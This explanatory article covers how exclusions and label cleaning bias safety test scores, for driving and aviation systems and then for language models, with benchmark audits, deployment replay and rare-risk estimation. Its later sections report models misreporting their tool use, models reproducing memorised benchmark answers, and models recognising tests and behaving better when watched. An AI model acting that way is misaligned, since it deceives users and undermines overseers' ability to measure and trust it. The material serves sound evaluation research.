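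Developers can unintentionally bias a test result if they check labels only where the system disagreed with them. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* describes a "data flywheel", in which developers collect apparent mistakes from vehicles in service, have annotators relabel them and retrain the model. This is a good way to improve training data, but rechecking only the failures in a test set can distort the failure rate. Suppose a system fails on 100 of 1,000 test cases, and annotators recheck those failures and drop 20 as doubtful. The failure rate falls from 10 per cent to 8.2 per cent (80/980). If a fifth of the 900 successes would have looked equally doubtful, dropping them too would return the rate to 10 per cent (80/800). Annotators should therefore recheck a random sample of successes along with the failures, without knowing which is which.

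When a case is unclear in service, the program should refer the patient to a specialist instead of reporting a healthy eye.

### Corrupt records

Testers may leave out a damaged record if the damage came from something that does not exist in the deployed product, such as a failing disk in the archive or a unit error made while copying a table. They have to identify the cause and then remove every record it affected, including those the system got right. Repairing a record is better, because it keeps the operating conditions it captured in the dataset. Even purely technical damage can be more common in some conditions than in others. If a recorder loses data mainly on very cold days, deleting the broken files leaves those days underrepresented.

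Most sensor faults do occur in operation, and leaving them out as corrupt data is the typical abuse of exclusions. Pai gives an example of excluding them openly. The requirements for an airport system's "No Entry" sign detector are based on the stated assumption that the camera works normally, is calibrated and firmly mounted, and transmits the scene faithfully. The safety assessment allows missed detections to cause a failure on at most four flights in 10,000.

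Suppose the camera is out of alignment on one flight in 1,000, and the detector then misses a sign on half of these flights. That alone would cause five failures in 10,000 flights, more than the whole allowance. Testing the detector only on images from a correctly aligned camera is fair if another part of the safety assessment covers misalignment, with its own failure rate and means of detection. Otherwise the test should include images from a misaligned camera.

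### Errors that could cause no harm

The same airport system shows what evidence a claim of harmlessness requires. Pai gives a top taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), a reaction time of 3 seconds for the pilot and a deceleration of 6 m/s². The aircraft therefore needs

15.4 × 3 + 15.4² / (2 × 6) ≈ 66 metres

to stop. The system has to detect signs from at most 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to confirm a sign. If the detector misses a sign at 120 metres, it will have more chances before a warning is due, so testers may leave that image out of the safety score.

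However, this argument depends on how quickly the aircraft can brake. On a slippery taxiway where it can slow down at only 3 m/s², stopping takes 86 metres, and with the same time for confirmation the detector would have to see signs from about 105 metres. If the ODD includes such taxiways, an error at 100 metres can contribute to an accident. Testers therefore have to calculate the limit for the worst permitted conditions, not the conditions in which the images were recorded. Caltech's "reasonable" subset of pedestrians did not include such a calculation.

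A developer might also argue that a case can be left out because somebody will catch the error. EASA accepts a version of this argument for AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. A tool may not need formal qualification if people or other software check its outputs fully and independently, but it does need qualification if a safety-related activity relies on unchecked outputs. Similarly, a developer who leaves out an error because "the pilot would notice" should show that pilots do notice under realistic workload. In Pai's example, the pilot is the main protection and the system exists to warn a distracted one, so the errors that matter most occur when the pilot is not looking.

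### What standards and laws require of test data

For road vehicles, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, a "publicly available specification", which is a preliminary form of standard. For data, it requires developers to identify insufficiencies, set requirements for the dataset, analyse its safety and verify it, according to a summary by the consultancy exida (2025). exida adds that it can be unclear how to meet these requirements. It advises developers to find the factors in the data that influence the model, check that the training and test sets cover their full range, and ensure that the model is used only where those factors stay within the range of the training data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* also regards existing standards as high-level guidance, and tries to trace each safety goal to a measurable property of the dataset.

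Aviation has several documents in progress but no finished rule specific to machine learning. EASA's concept paper, the most detailed of these, aims for complete and representative data. EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects but describes the 2024 version, Issue 02, as a first set of objectives and not definitive guidance. A proposed Issue 03 would extend the paper to more techniques and to systems that operate with little or no human involvement. EASA (2026) took comments on the proposal until 12 August.

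EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, would turn the general framework into detailed specifications. It responds to the part of the EU's AI Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems. The public comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not yet published its responses in September, and that a second proposal is meant to adapt the framework to individual fields of aviation.

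The industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 missed its June 2026 target. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, now with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information is due in June 2027. The first edition will also be narrow, because SAE International and EUROCAE limited the 2025 draft to models that learn from labelled data and do not change after deployment. In aircraft, the draft covers systems only up to assurance level C, which excludes functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

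Article 10 of the AI Act covers training, validation and test data for high-risk systems. *Data governance*, Standard Intelligence's guide for companies, calls it one of the most prescriptive parts of the law. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The last two requirements can conflict if a developer counts blurred images as errors, because deleting them makes the dataset less complete. Defining an error as a wrong label or a false value removes this conflict, since a blurred image can still be labelled correctly.

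As adopted in 2024, the Act does not apply Article 10 directly to aircraft, cars or trains, but works through changes to the laws for those sectors. Article 10 does apply to many medical devices, with an original start date of August 2027. That date became uncertain in 2025, when the European Commission proposed starting the high-risk rules only after confirming that standards or other support were available, according to a paper from the Council of the European Union. The Council then drafted its own amendments to the Act (Council of the European Union, 2026).

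DIN SPEC 92007, *Artificial intelligence* (DIN, June 2026), is a German specification that deals only with test data. It has chapters on the ODD, edge cases, representativeness, documentation, and keeping test data separate from development and safe from tampering. According to the project's published scope, it does not cover datasets for testing AI that can affect employees' health and safety at work. DIN gives no reason there for this exclusion, which rules out many industrial uses, such as a robot working beside people in a factory.

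iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* presents IEC PAS 63621, a new specification that covers data from planning to disposal and sets requirements for completeness and representativeness. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of medical device regulators, covers data collection, validation and performance after release.

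The most useful rules on exclusion come from medical publishing. Under STARD 2015, a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, researchers should explain how they handled missing and indeterminate results, separate planned analyses from exploratory ones, and include a diagram of the flow of participants through the study. Under CONSORT-AI, a 2020 checklist for randomised trials, researchers should state the exclusion criteria for input data as well as for patients, and explain how they dealt with poor-quality inputs. Neither checklist forbids any exclusion, but readers can work out from a complete report how much the exclusions could have changed the score.

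### A way to report exclusions

Testers of vehicles and aircraft could do the same. Before running the system, they would write down each permitted reason for leaving out a case, the measurement that decides it and the person who applies it. That person should not see the system's answers. DIN's chapters on versions, impartiality and separation from development are consistent with this practice, because a dated and protected list lets an outsider confirm that nobody changed the rules later.

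Engineers find some problems only after testing, for instance when they investigate a failure and discover that a camera was loose. Testers can then add a reason for leaving cases out, but they should apply it to all recordings from that camera, label it as a late decision and also publish the score from before the change. The MLEAP Consortium recommends using both the operational design domain (ODD) and feedback from the trained model to shape a dataset. Such feedback is a good reason to add cases to a test set, but not to remove them.

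The report would then give the counts for each reason. The following table shows a hypothetical test of the automated bus with 1,000 labelled pedestrians. Each pedestrian appears in only one row, and the detector's outputs are recorded even where the monitor would have rejected the scene.

| Group | Pedestrians | Found by the detector | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in the main score | 840 | 798 | 95.0% |
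| Outside the ODD | 40 | 22 | 55.0% |
| Inside the ODD, rejected by the monitor | 60 | 36 | 60.0% |
| Harmless if missed | 50 | 20 | 40.0% |
| File corrupt | 10 | not scored | – |
| All with a usable file | 990 | 876 | 88.5% |

The main score is 95.0 per cent, and the score without exclusions is 88.5 per cent. Neither fully describes how the bus performs in service. Of the 900 pedestrians who are inside the ODD, matter for safety and have a usable file, the detector found 798 and missed 42, and the monitor handed 60 to the fallback. An operator needs all three counts, since 60 handovers may be too many for the remote drivers on duty.

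The 40 pedestrians outside the ODD can be used to test the monitor. If it rejected 28 of them and accepted 12, its wrong acceptance rate was 30 per cent. If the detector missed seven of those 12, the bus would have driven on without detecting them, and the main score does not include those misses. Forty cases are too few for a precise rate, but enough to show that the exclusion depends on a monitor that doesn't yet work reliably.

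The counts should also show which slices the excluded cases came from. If 45 of the 60 rejected scenes were at night, the monitor in effect limits the bus to daytime service, and recall for night scenes is calculated from the few that remain. Testers should store the excluded records with their labels and the reason for each exclusion. If the operator later wants to run the bus in snow, the 40 out-of-domain records become part of the test set, as long as nobody has trained the detector on them.

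## Test sets for language models and agents

A language model is a program that writes text in response to a request (the prompt). The ODD of a bus can exclude snow, but a language model accepts almost any prompt. Users may ask for a poem, a tax calculation or a recipe for a poison, and no developer has listed the permitted inputs with their limits. An agent is a language model that can also run programs, browse the web or edit files, so it also depends on the state of every system it works with. Without a list of conditions, testers cannot calculate coverage and need another reference for judging whether a test set is representative.

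### What takes the place of an ODD

One substitute for a description of operating conditions is the developer's usage policy, which defines a failure but does not specify which requests to test or how common they are. In OpenAI's safety report for *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the main score is the share of answers that do not break the company's content rules. OpenAI built these tests around conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, so they are a stress set, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

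A stated deployment context is closer to an operational design domain (ODD). OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* describes a programming model that OpenAI does not intend to offer as a general chat assistant. OpenAI still publishes the model's chat test results but says it does not believe they reflect the real risk.

The third substitute is a record of real use, which supplies the requests and their frequencies. It corresponds to the target operational domain rather than the ODD because it contains whatever people asked, including requests the developer forbids.

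### Removing unfair tasks

Most published scores for language models come from fixed collections of tasks, and cleaning a collection can change the scores greatly. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can repair software. Each task is based on a bug that the developers of an open-source program have already fixed. The agent receives the bug report and the code, but not the tests used to check its repair. The repair must pass the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, as well as tests that check that the rest of the program still works.

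OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 programmers reviewed 1,699 of these tasks, with three people judging each one. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three found a serious problem, which removed 68.3 per cent of them. In one dropped task, the hidden test required the exact wording of a warning that the fault report did not mention. OpenAI selected 500 of the remaining tasks and called them SWE-bench Verified. Its model GPT-4o scored 16 per cent on the original benchmark and 33.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified.

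The exclusion formula gives a rough estimate of GPT-4o's score on the dropped tasks: (16 − 0.317 × 33.2) / 0.683 ≈ 8 per cent. Some of them were therefore solvable, and OpenAI concedes that its filter was probably too strict. The remaining tasks were also easier. About 22 per cent of the original tasks would take a programmer more than an hour, compared with 9 per cent of the new set. However, scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the filter removed impossible tasks.

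The reviewers flagged 61.1 per cent of the tasks for unfair tests and 38.3 per cent for vague descriptions. Dropping tasks with unfair tests is legitimate, because an unfair test is in effect a wrong label. Programming agents normally receive some vague requests, so dropping vague tasks makes the test less like real work. But 68.3 per cent of the tasks were dropped in total, so at most 7.2 per cent (68.3 − 61.1) had fair tests and were dropped for vagueness or another problem.

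OpenAI used SWE-bench to track whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous, so a low score was reassuring, unlike in eye screening. The impossible tasks made the models look less capable than they were.

### Why the cleaned test lost its value

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9 per cent. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4 per cent of them had serious flaws, mostly tests that rejected correct repairs.

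That percentage applies only to tasks chosen because o3 struggled with them. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4 per cent of the whole set, which is still well above the 5 to 10 per cent that Epoch AI, a research group, estimated earlier. The true share could be higher, because an audit of failures tends to miss tests that accept incomplete repairs.

The second problem was that models had been trained on the answers. The tasks come from public code, which developers also use as training data. OpenAI used one model to probe three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that the name came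 from a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later that year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. The estimates are compatible because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were too lenient.

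Models had reached 80.3 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, at least a third of the broken ones must have been marked as solved. Deleting the broken tasks would therefore remove undeserved passes as well as undeserved failures, and the total alone doesn't show whether the score would rise or fall.

### Errors that remain after cleaning

Testers can also correct faulty items instead of deleting them. *OptiMind* (2025) did this for benchmarks of planning problems that a model has to translate into mathematics. Experts found errors in 50 per cent of the test items in one benchmark and 41 per cent in another, and took a month to check and correct the benchmarks. They also found five issues in a version of the first benchmark that another team had already cleaned.

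*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) examined whether models still fail once the labels are right. The researchers inspected every model error by hand and revised the faulty questions. On one benchmark, the average number of errors per model fell from 56.2 to 9.9, so faults in the benchmark had caused most of the apparent failures. On another, it fell only from 16.6 to 15.0. Almost every model still made mistakes on almost every cleaned benchmark, apart from some very simple arithmetic. The counts are out of date because they cover models available in early 2025, but faulty labels were then hiding real failures on easy questions.

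*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which corrects a benchmark on the meanings of words in context, suggests rechecking a random sample of unflagged items to estimate how many wrong labels remain. Corrected labels can also reveal memorisation, because a model that had memorised the old public answers would keep giving them, and its accuracy should fall on the items whose labels changed.

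### Replaying real conversations

However well testers clean a fixed collection, it cannot show how often a model will misbehave in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI estimates this from its own traffic:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT conversations.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
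3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Use another model to check the replies for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour, and search separately for new kinds.
5. After release, repeat the measurement on real traffic and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model, in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, in use |
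|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecasts of model behavior were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast, for calculator hacking, was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the test software and the real service, rather than to changes in what users asked.

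The replayed conversations predicted changes in the rates of forbidden content better than OpenAI's stress set of difficult prompts. Across three model releases, 13 of these rates changed by at least half. Replay predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them and the stress set for seven. For example, results on the stress set suggested that GPT-5.1 would help with violent wrongdoing more often than GPT-5, but the rate in use fell from 35.2 to 19.7.

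Replay did not clearly beat the simplest forecast, which is that nothing will change. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average. The team had also improved its software after GPT-5.4's release, although it finalised the new forecasts before looking at the results.

Calculator hacking is the best example of a behaviour that hand-written prompts missed. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, and nobody had written a test for this. A later search of replayed conversations found it, so the method would have revealed it before release. Finding one fairly common behaviour is only weak evidence of how reliably the search finds rarer ones.

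### Which conversations are missing

OpenAI removes names and other identifying details and uses only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats and conversations from business accounts, its own employees and the API. Conversations with attached files are missing for technical reasons.

These exclusions may be informative in the same way as missing eye photographs, because someone with an embarrassing or illegal request has more reason to choose a temporary chat. The accuracy check cannot reveal this bias, because the forecasts and the later measurements both come from the filtered traffic. Williams and colleagues say their rates best represent the filtered traffic.

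Outsiders cannot access these records, so the researchers repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still small enough to distinguish common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and websites. For 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI employees, a second model simulated the tools' responses. A judge model could no longer tell simulated sessions from real ones when the simulating model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to online services. OpenAI used only sessions for which it had the complete code, so the method remains untested on other kinds of agent work.

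### Estimating rare harmful answers

OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, so one safe answer is weak evidence that it handles the prompt safely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times, choosing words with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 per cent of them.

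To avoid generating so many answers, they alter the model's internal signals to make an unsafe version, sample from that version and weight each harmful answer:

weight = probability of the answer from the real model / probability from the unsafe version

Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the unsafe version is 2,000 times as likely as the real model to produce each one. The real model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, but it requires access to the model's internals.

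The model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia. For one rewording of the question, the estimate was 19 per cent. A test set with only one version of each question can therefore miss most of the risk.

Angell and colleagues also used 30 per cent of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. But each original request had 25 rewordings, and they describe splitting the rewordings at random. Almost every original request would then have rewordings in both parts of the split, so the result applies to new wordings of requests already sampled, but not to new requests.

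Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from small tests to large deployments. For each prompt they estimate p, the probability of a harmful answer. They then use the ten riskiest prompts to fit a curve for Q(n), the level of p that one prompt in n exceeds:

−ln Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

The constants C and k come from the fit. If one prompt in 100 exceeds 0.1 per cent and one in 1,000 exceeds 1 per cent, the curve predicts that one in 100,000 exceeds about 13 per cent. When the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and this assumption fails if attackers adapt.

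*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of extreme answers, such as excessively long ones, without access to the model's internals or a record of real prompts. The method generates prompts by a fixed random procedure and searches in stages for increasingly extreme answers. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of four stages, the estimated probability is one in 10,000. The method needed as few as 200 answers. However, the prompts are strings of word fragments that need not resemble anything a person would type, and Eshra and colleagues state that their probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

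### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a pedestrian detector, a language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. OpenAI reports that such awareness has already affected the results of some tests for misaligned behaviour.

To measure how recognisable different tests are, Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own conversations came from tests. It classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99 to 100 per cent of each group of conventional tests. The model seemed to recognise the tests from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Reweighting cannot correct for this, because conventional tests contain almost no cases that look like ordinary use.

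A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.018 per cent of real conversations and 26.8 per cent of transcripts from tests for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of a model's own aims. The second figure is high mainly because more than half the transcripts came from one of the 15 tests, where the rate was 43.7 per cent. Weighting each test equally gives an average of about 4.5 per cent, which is still some 250 times the rate in real use.

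Training can increase this awareness. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker from the testing organisation Apollo Research reports that it rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent between an early and a late stage of one training run. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports a rise from 20 to 80 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, on artificial scenarios very similar to some used in its training. This is a form of leakage from training to test, even if no scenario appears in both.

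More recently, Forkast reported that Apollo found remarks about being tested in 16 per cent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may just mention them less often. In eight of the 15 scheming tests, GPT-5.2 never wrote that it was being tested, but when asked, it identified almost every transcript from those eight as a test.
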